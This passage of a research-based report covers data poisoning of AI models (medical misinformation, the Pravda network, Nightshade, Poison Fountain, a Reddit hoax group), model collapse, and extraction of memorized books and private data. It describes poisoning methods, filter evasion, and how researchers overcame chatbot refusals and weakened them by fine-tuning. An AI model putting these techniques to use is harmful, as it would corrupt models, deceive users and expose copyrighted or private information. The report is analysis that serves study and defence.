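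The models had 1.3 billion and 4 billion weights. For the larger one, the researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. That took about 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. Clinicians then checked the output for harmful content without knowing which model had written each passage. The poisoned model produced 4.8% more harmful content than the clean one.

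This is a modest increase, but it came from ordinary prompts with no trigger. The percentage of poisoned text therefore probably matters more here than the number of documents, as with the product preferences discussed earlier. Alber and colleagues made the same assumption when they estimated that an attack on the largest version of Llama 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles. Writing them would cost less than $100. Their experiments do not establish whether 2,000 articles would be enough, and the estimate leaves out the work of getting 40,000 past a developer's filters.

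The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on standard medical tests such as MedQA and PubMedQA, so the tests did not reveal the damage. These tests measure general medical knowledge, and a model can answer most of the questions correctly while repeating falsehoods about one subject. The researchers tried to repair the poisoned models with better prompts, further fine-tuning and retrieval of reliable documents, but none of these solved the problem.

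They had more success with checking the answers. Their method uses a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships between medical concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. The software works in three steps:

1. Find the medical terms in the model's answer.
2. Turn each claim into a pair of terms and the relationship between them.
3. Look for a matching relationship in the graph, and flag the answer if there is none.

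The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful passages caught (recall) with the share of flagged passages that really are harmful (precision), was 85.7%:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a recall of 0.919, this gives a precision of about 0.80, so roughly one in five flagged passages was harmless. That may be acceptable if a flag only prompts someone to look again, but it would be irritating if the software blocked every flagged answer.

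This kind of check should work whether the model learned a claim in training or retrieved it a moment earlier. It would probably have flagged bixonimania, since a graph built from established medical knowledge would not include it. It would also flag a newly discovered real disease until someone updated the graph. Whoever maintains the graph also has to keep fake papers out of it, which the reviewers at *Cureus* failed to do for their journal.

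### The Pravda network

The dispute over the Pravda network concerns a much larger attempt to influence chatbots. The network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few human readers, and the project suggested that the articles might be meant for the crawlers that collect training data, a tactic it called LLM grooming.

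NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. It tested each chatbot with 15 false stories, each phrased in three ways, for a total of 450 answers. The chatbots debunked the story in 48% of cases and gave no useful answer in 18%. Fifty-six answers linked directly to the network's false articles.

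Those links are good evidence of retrieval, at least in the answers that contained them. The 33% figure measures how chatbots respond when someone raises a known piece of propaganda, often in a leading way, not how often ordinary users encounter the network's claims. NewsGuard chose stories that it knew the network was spreading, and only one of its three phrasings was neutral. Another assumed that the story was true, and the third asked for help in spreading it.

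Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok and collected 416 answers. Only 5% repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to a Pravda site, mostly with a warning that the claim was disputed or the source unreliable. These references came mainly in response to narrow questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that the cause was a shortage of good sources rather than successful manipulation.

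The two explanations overlap, because anyone who publishes millions of articles on obscure subjects will fill some data voids, intentionally or not. But the lower rates count against the idea that the network has broadly changed what chatbots say about Russia and Ukraine. The 5% figure is rather uncertain because it comes from only 13 questions, and a different choice of subjects could easily have doubled or halved it.

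Later audits in 2025 covered more than this one network. In August, NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false news claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributed this largely to web search, which lets chatbots answer questions about recent events but also brings in unreliable pages. In October, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, reported the results of putting 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. The figure was about a quarter for questions worded to elicit propaganda and just over a tenth for neutral ones.

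All of these audits tested chatbots roughly as the public uses them, with search available, so they cannot show how much of the propaganda is in the models' weights. Comparing open-weight models from before and after the network's expansion would be a clearer test. A researcher could run them offline and ask repeatedly, in neutral wording, about claims that only Pravda sites had published. If the newer models repeated those claims and the older ones did not, the network's content would have reached the training data as well as the search results.

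## Artists and protesters who poison training data

Researchers did most of the poisoning described so far, to find out what an attacker could do. Some artists and activists now poison data to discourage AI companies from taking their work or to damage the models. The best-known tool for pictures is Nightshade, which Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023; final version 2024) presented as a way to deter scraping without permission. It changes pictures so slightly that people hardly notice, but a text-to-image diffusion model that trains on them learns the wrong content for a word. After enough altered pictures of dogs, for example, the model draws a cat when a user asks for a dog.

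An earlier tool, Glaze, hinders people who fine-tune their own copy of a model on 10 to 20 pictures by one artist to imitate that artist's style. It depends on the artist having protected most of those pictures. Nightshade targets the base model that everyone uses, and altered pictures will always be a small minority of that model's training data.

### Why a small minority can be enough

Shan and colleagues pointed out that the number of pictures needed to poison a diffusion model depends on how many of its training pictures concern the target word. Many people had assumed that it would take millions, because the models train on hundreds of millions. In LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used training set of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the nouns in the captions are each linked to fewer than 240,000 pictures, or 0.04% of the total. The researchers call this concept sparsity.

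The researchers first tried a crude attack, pairing pictures of one thing with captions for another. They trained a small model from scratch on 1 million pictures, with an average of 2,260 clean pictures related to each target concept. Adding 500 mislabelled pictures made the model generate the wrong thing 77% of the time, according to an automatic classifier, and adding 1,000 raised this to 92%. But software that checks whether captions match their pictures caught most of the mislabelled ones.

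Nightshade keeps the natural picture and its honest caption. It exploits the fact that these diffusion models don't work on pixels directly. A feature extractor, F, first turns each picture into a more compact set of numbers. Nightshade looks for a small change δ to a dog picture x that brings its features close to those of a cat picture y:

minimise the distance between F(x + δ) and F(y), with δ small enough to escape notice

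A person still sees a dog in the altered image, but the diffusion loss trains the network to recover cat-like features from noise when the caption mentions a dog.

The altered pictures also reinforce one another because Nightshade steers them towards typical examples of the same wrong concept, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up. The gradients of ordinary dog pictures partly cancel out because the pictures differ in breed, pose and background.

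### How many altered pictures it took

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on the small model and on three existing ones, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, which they updated with 100,000 more pictures. They attacked 121 concepts, 91 of them objects and 30 art styles. The models drew the wrong content 70 to 80% of the time with 50 altered pictures, and more than 84% of the time with 200. The attack also succeeded 72 to 90% of the time when the researchers prepared the pictures with one model and used them against another.

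The paper's headline figure of about 100 pictures comes from adding the poison to three existing models in a fairly small update. If dogs appear in about 0.1% of captions, a random 100,000 pictures include only about 100 of dogs, so 100 altered pictures would match the clean ones in number. A full training run would include far more clean pictures of dogs. When the researchers added clean pictures of a concept to the small model's training data, the number of altered pictures needed grew in proportion, averaging about 2% of the number of clean ones.

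The table applies that 2% to LAION-Aesthetic, which is a rough extrapolation from a model trained on 1 million pictures to a dataset 600 times as large.

| Concept | Share of pictures, including related words | Clean pictures | 2% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 394,000 |
| Face | 0.85% | 5.1 million | 102,000 |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,500 |
| Anime | 0.036% | 216,000 | 4,300 |
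| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,400 |

A few thousand artists could plausibly supply enough poisoned images to corrupt what a model generates for "anime", but probably not for "portrait". The finding that 250 documents can poison a language model does not apply to Nightshade, because Nightshade attacks ordinary words rather than a rare trigger.

The damage spreads to related words, so users cannot avoid it by rephrasing a prompt. With 200 altered pictures per concept, Stable Diffusion XL produced the wrong content for 96% of prompts naming the concept and 94% of prompts naming the most closely related words. The rate fell to 79% and then 36% for more distant words, and to 5% for unrelated ones, which is no worse than a clean model. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled "puppy" and "husky". Poisoning "fantasy art" changed pictures in the style of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, but not those in the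 style of Van Gogh.

With enough separate attacks, the whole model deteriorated. Its FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures (lower is better), rose from 15.0 before the attacks to 39.6 after attacks on 250 concepts and 47.4 after attacks on 500. Pure noise scores 49.4. But 250 attacks with 100 pictures each require 25,000 altered pictures, which would be a fifth of the total if the update had the usual 100,000 clean ones. Protesters are very unlikely to reach that share of a commercial training set.

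### Removing the alterations

Shan and colleagues also tested defences. Filters that looked for unusually high loss or for mismatched captions found only 47% of the altered pictures. Having an AI model write new captions for every picture, as several developers now do, lowered the attack's success rate by less than six percentage points. The captioning model usually captioned an altered picture of a dog as a dog, which is the caption the attack relies on.

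They argued that better detection would still benefit artists, because a developer who discards the altered pictures no longer trains on them. That argument fails if the developer can clean the pictures and keep them, as Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) did in *LightShed*. Nightshade is free to download, so they could produce as many altered pictures as they wanted and learn what the alterations have in common. LightShed uses these shared features to recognise an altered picture and then, according to the University of Cambridge, restore it to something like the original. It recognised 99.98% of the pictures altered by Nightshade and flagged no unaltered ones. It also worked on Glaze and other tools.

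A new version of Nightshade might evade LightShed for a while. But artists cannot update copies that others have already collected, and developers can use newer removal methods on those copies later. Even simple processing may help developers. In their study of anti-AI tools, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which enlarging a picture weakened this type of protection.

There is less evidence about newer image generators, many of which use flow matching and a different network design. *BlurGuard* (2025) describes a protection that outperformed older ones on nearly every measure when tested with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, but it is meant to stop people from editing a picture with AI, which involves no training. Such protection can also backfire. According to *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025), the alterations sometimes made the edited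 picture follow the user's prompt more closely. Neither result shows what a current model would learn from Nightshade's pictures.

### Real use of the image tools

Artists downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, and Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025) puts total downloads of Nightshade and Glaze at more than 8.8 million. Downloads don't show how many altered pictures are online or how many of those developers have collected. Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 Reddit posts about actions against AI, which named Nightshade and Glaze more often than any other tool. Most posts about such tools only discussed them.

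Nobody has publicly shown that Nightshade changed a commercial model. An outsider would find this hard to prove, because image generators make mistakes for many reasons and their developers rarely publish the training data. Nightshade could still serve its purpose if the risk of poisoning persuaded companies to buy licences, which Shan and colleagues name as a goal. However, LightShed makes the threat less credible.

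### Poison Fountain

The most ambitious text-poisoning project is Poison Fountain, which became widely known in January 2026. Its founders want to harm AI in general, whereas most artists want to protect particular works. On their website, they call machine intelligence a threat to humanity and write that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that an insider, the only source for this claim, told *The Register* that the members work for major American AI companies.

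The project runs a service that generates a new page of faulty text and code for each request. Website owners who support the project forward requests from AI crawlers to this service, so the crawlers collect the faulty pages as if they belonged to the owners' sites. Because each page is new, developers cannot block the material by looking for exact copies.

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026 and had three people check 322 of them by hand. The checkers found at least one defect in 68% of those, such as an invented fact, a misused programming function or broken logic. They found no errors in the rest, so some of the intended poison may just be extra training data.

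Public filters do little to separate this material from honest pages. The filters behind StarCoder2, an open coding model, accepted 93.6% of the faulty code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, and defects were almost as common in the accepted pages as in the full set. That test assumes that someone first puts the code into public repositories, because StarCoder2's data come from those rather than from web pages. Three sets of text filters accepted 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the service's text, and 0.2%, 0.3% and 55.3% of genuine technical documentation, which suggests that they depended on the style of the pages rather than the errors. Graf and colleagues found that planted web comments also survived filtering unevenly.

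There is little evidence that the pages reach training sets. Common Crawl's six monthly archives from January to June 2026 held 14 pages from Poison Fountain, all from the developer's own address. The researchers also checked one site that a supporter had set up independently and found no record of it in Common Crawl. AI companies also run their own crawlers and don't disclose what these collect, so the true number could be much higher.

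The faulty page that did reach FineWeb came from another tool, Nepenthes, which wastes crawlers' time by leading them through an endless maze of generated pages. The researchers searched two of the crawls behind FineWeb, which contain more than 443 million documents, and found one page from the maze, with the same timestamp as Common Crawl's copy. The version of FineWeb they searched ends in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so the search could not show whether that project succeeded. They also did not train a model on the output of any of these tools.

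The project depends heavily on one developer, who wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit forum and announced 11 new versions of the generator there between February and June 2026. Contributors claimed in 39.5% of the discussions that the method works and expressed doubt in 16.3%.

### The Reddit joke about rabies

A separate Reddit community invents false stories for AI systems to repeat. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls it r/poison, although the Reddit spokesperson quoted there calls it r/poisonai. It started in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, and describes itself as a place to discuss data poisoning and AI scrapers. According to *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben* (Schurter, 2026), its members wanted to draw attention to AI's problems. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*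 describes a broader hope among such activists that future models will become too unreliable to use, and warns of collateral damage.

The community posts the same absurd claim many times in the style of ordinary human conversation, which AI companies value. Its greatest success was a story that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after the vice president bit him. For a time, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary presented the death as fact.

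The summary almost certainly came from retrieval, though AdNews describes the model as having absorbed the story. Dellinger (2026) wrote about the summary on 25 June, in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*. That was at most 18 days after the supposed death, too soon for the models, which come from other companies such as Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, to have learned the story in training. Reddit took no action against the community because it considers the posts "clearly satire".

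### Whether poison lowers a model's overall quality

Poison Fountain has no trigger and no single target. Its founders hope to make models worse at everything, so the relevant measure is general performance. Halder and colleagues studied this by training language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text that contained different amounts of poison. The poison was either gibberish or text that switched into French. They then measured perplexity on clean text and calculated Δ, the relative increase over a matching model trained without poison. The results roughly followed a power law:

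Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poison rate, measured as a share of tokens, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison rate falls.

Standard theory predicts an exponent of 2. Imagine a model with a single weight, w, whose best value for clean text is zero, and suppose that the loss near that point is ½hw², a smooth bowl. Poison adds a sideways pull of strength εg. The combined loss is lowest at about w = −εg/h, so the weight moves by an amount proportional to ε. Putting that value back into the clean loss gives an increase of

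½h × (εg/h)² = ε²g²/(2h)

A bowl-shaped loss is nearly flat at the bottom, so a small change to the weights there raises the loss very little. Halder and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of weights, as long as the loss is smooth and the model has reached the minimum. Their own models did not behave this way. The fitted exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length.

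The following figures are invented to show why this matters. In every row, a poison rate of 1% raises perplexity by 4%.

| Exponent a | Damage at 1% poison | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.04% | 0.0004% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 0.13% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

Filtering out 90% of the poison removes 99% of the damage if damage grows with the square of the amount of poison, but only about 68% if it grows with the square root.

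The researchers' explanation for a lower exponent is that language contains many rare patterns, which models learn slowly, and training stops before a model has learned them all. Longer training leaves fewer of these patterns unlearned, but it also gives the poison more time to act on the slowly learned parts of the model. Suppose the unlearned part shrinks with training time T as T^(−β), while the effect of the poison grows as εT^γ. The two are equal when T = ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and each is then ε^(β/(β+γ)). Since the extra loss depends on the square of such errors, the exponent is

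a = 2β/(β + γ)

If β is twice γ, for example, a is 4/3. The link to real language models requires several assumptions, including that training stops near this balance point. The researchers also solved a simplified model exactly, without those assumptions. In one typical setting, the exponent was 1 when clean data were plentiful for every feature the model had to learn, and ½ when clean data were scarce.

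This offers protesters little hope. In the invented example, a poison rate of one in a million would raise perplexity by only 0.04%, even with an exponent of 0.5. Poison Fountain would need about 97,000 surviving pages to make up one in a million of the documents that Reflection had for Beam after removing exact duplicates. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than studies of backdoors do, and warn that the law may not hold at very low rates.

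Perplexity could fail to reflect the kind of harm that Poison Fountain intends, though. A model may predict clean text as well as before and still make a particular programming error more often. The service's text is also not gibberish, and Zhang and colleagues found that a language model assigned it a lower perplexity than the real web text in FineWeb. But the service spreads its errors over many subjects, and for most subjects a great deal of correct text counteracts the errors.

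### Accidental pollution and model collapse

AI models have put far more machine-written text on the web than any protest group has, and later models train on some of it. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested a closed loop of this kind in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The output got worse with each generation and eventually became repetitive nonsense.

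When models learn from other models' output, rare material disappears first. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand of the words in a text, and a model that has learned this proportion exactly writes 1,000 words. The chance that its output doesn't contain the word is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the word is missing, a second model that learned only the proportions in that output would never use it, and neither would any of its successors.

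The experiment mostly replaced the old data in each generation, which developers have no reason to do. In the same study, keeping a tenth of the real text made the decline much milder. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept all the earlier data and added each generation's output to it. In a simple linear model, the error then never exceeded about 1.64 (π²/6) times that of the first generation, but it grew without limit when new output replaced the old data. Their tests with small language and image models also showed no collapse when the data accumulated.

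Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Strong Model Collapse* that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Their proof assumes that the synthetic data are of lower quality than the real data and that nobody selects or corrects them.

Developers do select the synthetic data they train on. The makers of Motif 3, Mellum2 and several of the image generators described earlier add it on purpose, and models have continued to improve as its use has grown. DeepSeek removed text written by weaker models, which fits this pattern because the quality of machine-written text seems to matter more than its origin. Unlabelled machine text from the web is harder to manage, especially on subjects that few people write about. Web archives from before 2022 contain very little of it, but they contain nothing about later events.

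## Books recovered from language models

Extraction recovers training data from a finished model, and the longest texts researchers have recovered this way are books. In 2025, researchers gave an open model only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and obtained an almost perfect copy of the book. But most of the models they tested could reproduce little of most books, and in 2026 researchers disagreed sharply about how to measure how much of a book a model can reproduce.

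### The 50-token test

The standard test gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether the model continues with exactly the next 50, or about 37 English words.

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so a single attempt can fail even if the model has memorized the passage. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated how likely the model was to produce the whole continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

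Anyone with the model's weights can compute these probabilities in one pass through the text, without generating anything. The table shows how quickly the product falls, assuming for simplicity that every token has the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 |
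| 0.87 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 0.50 | about 1 in a quadrillion | about a quadrillion |

A model's predictions are much less certain on ordinary prose outside its training data than any of these rows implies. If its perplexity on a novel were 10, for example, it would produce a given 50-token continuation about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. An exact match of this length is therefore very strong evidence that the passage is in the weights, unless the text is one that anyone could continue, such as a list of consecutive numbers.

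Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating it. The version of Meta's Llama 1 with 30 billion weights had a 35.2% chance of generating one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, or about one success in three attempts. They set the threshold for scientific purposes and note that a court might want a higher one, because a text that appears once in thousands of attempts poses little practical risk.

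### From short passages to whole books

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and others recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2 word for word, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023, researchers did the same with ChatGPT. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples, some containing personal information, for $200 in fees, according to Mireshghallah's *Emergent Misalignment Through the Lens of Non-verbatim Memorization* (2025).

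Most early studies reported averages over random samples of training data. Copyright cases concern particular works, so Cooper and colleagues measured memorization of individual books. They tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have trained on. For each book, they repeated the test after moving the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, which took about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*. This shows how much of a book a model has memorized and which parts.

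Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B, with 70 billion weights, had memorized a few almost completely, including George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Starting from the opening words of the Harry Potter book and choosing the most probable token each time, the model reproduced the whole book with few errors.

This Llama 3 model was trained on more than 200 tokens per weight, so it cannot have stored all of its training data. Its nearly complete copy of a 300-page novel is a rare exception that would not show up in an average over the training data.

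### Four commercial systems

The open models in that study simply continue a text. Commercial chatbots are also trained to refuse certain requests, and their operators may filter the output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether these protections prevent the extraction of long texts. In August and September 2025, they gave four systems the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. They then measured how much of the book appeared in the output, counting only long, nearly exact matches.

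| System | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered | Refusals to overcome first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | yes |

Each figure comes from a single run, with settings the researchers chose separately for that system, so the figures can't be used to rank the systems by how much they have memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which ended its run, so its 4.0% may reflect the refusal more than the contents of the weights.

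The Harry Potter book was also unusually easy to recover. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had already memorized, which made recovery more likely, but in most of their experiments on 11 copyrighted books they recovered 10% or less of the book. The main exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from which they recovered at least 94% of each of four books, two copyrighted and two in the public domain.

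The researchers informed the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By then, their method still worked on some of the systems, and Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application. All four models date from 2025. Their successors may have different training data, refusals and filters, so these percentages may not hold for them.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

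Customers can fine-tune some commercial models on their own examples, which may weaken the training that makes a model refuse. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write full passages from short plot descriptions. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books absent from the fine-tuning data. By their measure, the models reproduced up to 85 to 90% of a book. The longest unbroken passages ran to more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had never reproduced more than 26 words in a row.

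Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels also made the models reproduce books by other authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, had about the same effect, but machine-written stories had much less. Liu and colleagues conclude that the books were already stored in the weights and that fine-tuning on real literature made them easier to extract.

Their results with the largest Llama 3.1 model support this. Meta has published its weights from before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, so the two versions can be compared. The earlier version reproduced as many as 2,680 consecutive words of one book. Assistant training suppressed most of the copying, and fine-tuning on Murakami's writing restored much of it.

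The dispute is mainly about the 85 to 90% score. To calculate it, software compares each output with the book and marks every run of at least five words that they share, ignoring five-word runs that also appear in the summary. It then combines the marks from 100 outputs for each excerpt. The score is the percentage of the book's words marked at least once.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects this measure. Cooper, who co-wrote both of the earlier book studies, wrote the note in September after people considering lawsuits had asked whether they could cite the figure. Cooper accepts the longest passages as genuine extraction and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a great deal of memorized text. The objections are to the percentage and to what Liu and colleagues infer from it:

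- **Short matches.** Five words are far below the usual minimum of about 37, and phrases such as "she looked out of the" turn up by chance. The models also had many chances, since the 100 outputs per excerpt add up to about 100 times the length of the book. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the score was between 20 and 51% although no single output contained more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.
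- **Leaks through the prompt.** The summaries are about half as long as the excerpts and keep the names and the order of events. Suppose a summary says that Anna sets off early with her brother Paul and walks to the station. A model could easily write "Anna and Paul walked to the station" without having memorized the book. If the book contains that sentence, the software counts all seven words, because no five of them appear together in the summary.
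- **No test on unseen books.** A model cannot have memorized a book published after its training, so any score on such a book would be a false alarm. Liu and colleagues did not run this test. GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning on machine-written stories, a condition that they had described as giving almost no extraction.
- **Cost and usefulness.** Liu and colleagues suggest that such output could replace the originals. Cooper estimates that generating the text from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, which is roughly $140 per book. The matching fragments are also scattered through other text, and nobody could put them in order without a copy of the book.

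A later version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* does not mention Cooper's note, but it contains three analyses that bear on these objections. One breaks the score down by the length of the matching run:

| Fine-tuning data | Average score | 5–9 words | 10–19 words | 20–49 words | 50 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other books by the same author | 35.2% | 89.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Murakami, tested on other authors | 48.5% | 76.6% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% |

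These figures largely confirm the first objection. In the Murakami experiments, runs of at least 50 words covered about 2.7% of the average book (48.5% × 5.6%), and runs of at least 20 words covered about 5.7%. The usual minimum of 37 words is between those lengths, so runs that meet it covered roughly 3 to 6% of a book on average. When the models were fine-tuned on the same author, the average was about 1%.

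For a few books, however, GPT-4o reproduced large portions of the text. Runs of more than 50 words in its output covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how much of the score is due to chance by comparing a model's output about one book with an unrelated book. The average score was 11.1%, well below the main results. This estimate doesn't account for information leaked through the prompt, because the summaries described a different book from the one being scored.

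The remaining analysis, which addresses leaks more directly, covered 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model. The overlap between summary and excerpt had almost no correlation with the longest match (always within ±0.09). This suggests that the summaries did not produce the long passages, but Cooper had not claimed that they did. The analysis does not test the short matches, which make up most of the score.

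The abstract that Liu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 still gives the figure of 85 to 90%. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that fine-tuning can make a commercial model reproduce long passages of some popular books. The percentage is a poor estimate of how much of a book the weights contain, because it mixes memorized text with an unknown number of chance matches.

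### Why models memorize some texts and not others

Research since 2021 has found three main influences on how much text a tester can extract. The first is repetition, because each additional copy of a passage in the training data further lowers the model's loss on it. The second is model size, since a model with more weights can store more detail. The third is prompt length. A longer prompt makes it clearer which text the model should continue, although it doesn't change the weights. Five words might begin thousands of documents, while 50 probably begin only one.

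The text itself matters too. Duan, Khona and colleagues name its complexity, along with the number of repetitions, as the main drivers of memorization.

Repetition helps explain why the most memorized books are famous ones, which people quote, review and pirate. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's score and its number of ratings on the website Goodreads, which means popularity accounts for roughly half of the variation in the ranking. Chance matches may have distorted this result, because the scores come from the disputed measure.

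Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the longest passages they had extracted, to find out whether scattered quotations could explain the memorization. About 90% of those over 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% were still missing when punctuation and capital letters were ignored, so most were on the web in some form. They also found 80 of the 81 books in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection, and suspect that developers trained on complete copies. This is plausible, but popular books would be in such large collections whether or not a particular developer had used them.

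A book's presence in the training data is not enough for a model to memorize it. All 200 books in the study by Cooper and colleagues came from Books3, so a model trained on the whole collection had trained on each of them at least once, yet most models memorized few or none. The number of additional copies elsewhere probably explains much of the difference in memorization between books. It cannot by itself explain why one model memorizes a book that another model with similar data does not, and Cooper and colleagues write that the reasons are "not fully understood".

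### Personal data and passwords

The 50-token test uses length as a proxy for how unlikely a match would be without memorization. This works for books but is too strict for short secrets. A password of 12 random letters and digits is only a few tokens long, but there are about 3 × 10²¹ possibilities, so a model that outputs a particular one has almost certainly memorized it. A seven-digit local phone number has 10 million possibilities, so a match on the first attempt is still good evidence. A common name or birth year proves little, because the model could have guessed it.

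A model can also leak private information without repeating it word for word. Revealing someone's diagnosis does the same harm in any wording, but a test for exact matches would miss a paraphrase. Mireshghallah, who later co-wrote *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, argued in the 2025 talk that people overrate word-for-word memorization of pretraining data, and named memorization of fine-tuning data in paraphrased form as a potentially bigger problem.

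Fine-tuning carries a particular risk for companies that use their own records. These datasets are often small, and developers may train on them several times, which makes the model more likely to memorize each record. Liu and colleagues also cite work in which fine-tuning on data containing personal information brought back personal information from earlier training.

Researchers can compare a book extracted from a language model with the original, but someone who extracts a secret has no original to check it against, and language models readily generate false but plausible names and numbers. An attacker can test a password by trying to log in, but may have no way to check a medical detail, which could harm the person it names even if it is false.

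Published code makes up about a third of Beam's data, and it can contain passwords and access keys that programmers left in it. The owner can make a leaked password useless by cancelling it, but people cannot replace their medical history.

Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates and by searching the data for patterns that look like keys or identity numbers. They can also filter a model's output. In the fine-tuning experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty answer with a notice naming the book it had been about to quote. Such a filter needs a list of protected texts, though, and no such list exists for everyone's private information. It also doesn't protect a model whose weights are public, because users can run the model without it. Differential privacy limits each record's influence during training, so it doesn't depend on recognising the secret afterwards.

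### What courts have decided about memorized text

Memorization raises two separate copyright questions: whether a chatbot's answer copies a work, and whether the model itself contains a copy. If the model does contain a copy, distributing it could infringe copyright even if nobody extracts the text. Cooper and colleagues note that courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which could in principle include a model.

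American courts have ruled mainly on training so far. In two 2025 rulings, on Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, judges found that training on books can be fair use, an exception to copyright. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judges noted the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. *The New York Times* offered such evidence when it sued OpenAI in December 2023. According to Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*, a 127-page exhibit shows GPT-4 reproducing large parts of the newspaper's articles when given their opening sentences.

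Proof that a model has memorized some books would help some authors more than others, because memorization varies greatly between books. Cooper and colleagues think this variation could make class actions harder, since these depend on many authors having similar claims.

The Munich Regional Court decided both questions against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had sued over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports GEMA's argument that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple questions. The court compared the answers with the original lyrics and, as PwC's *LG München* explains, ruled out coincidence because the texts were so long and complex. The 50-token test rests on essentially the same reasoning, although the court set no minimum length.

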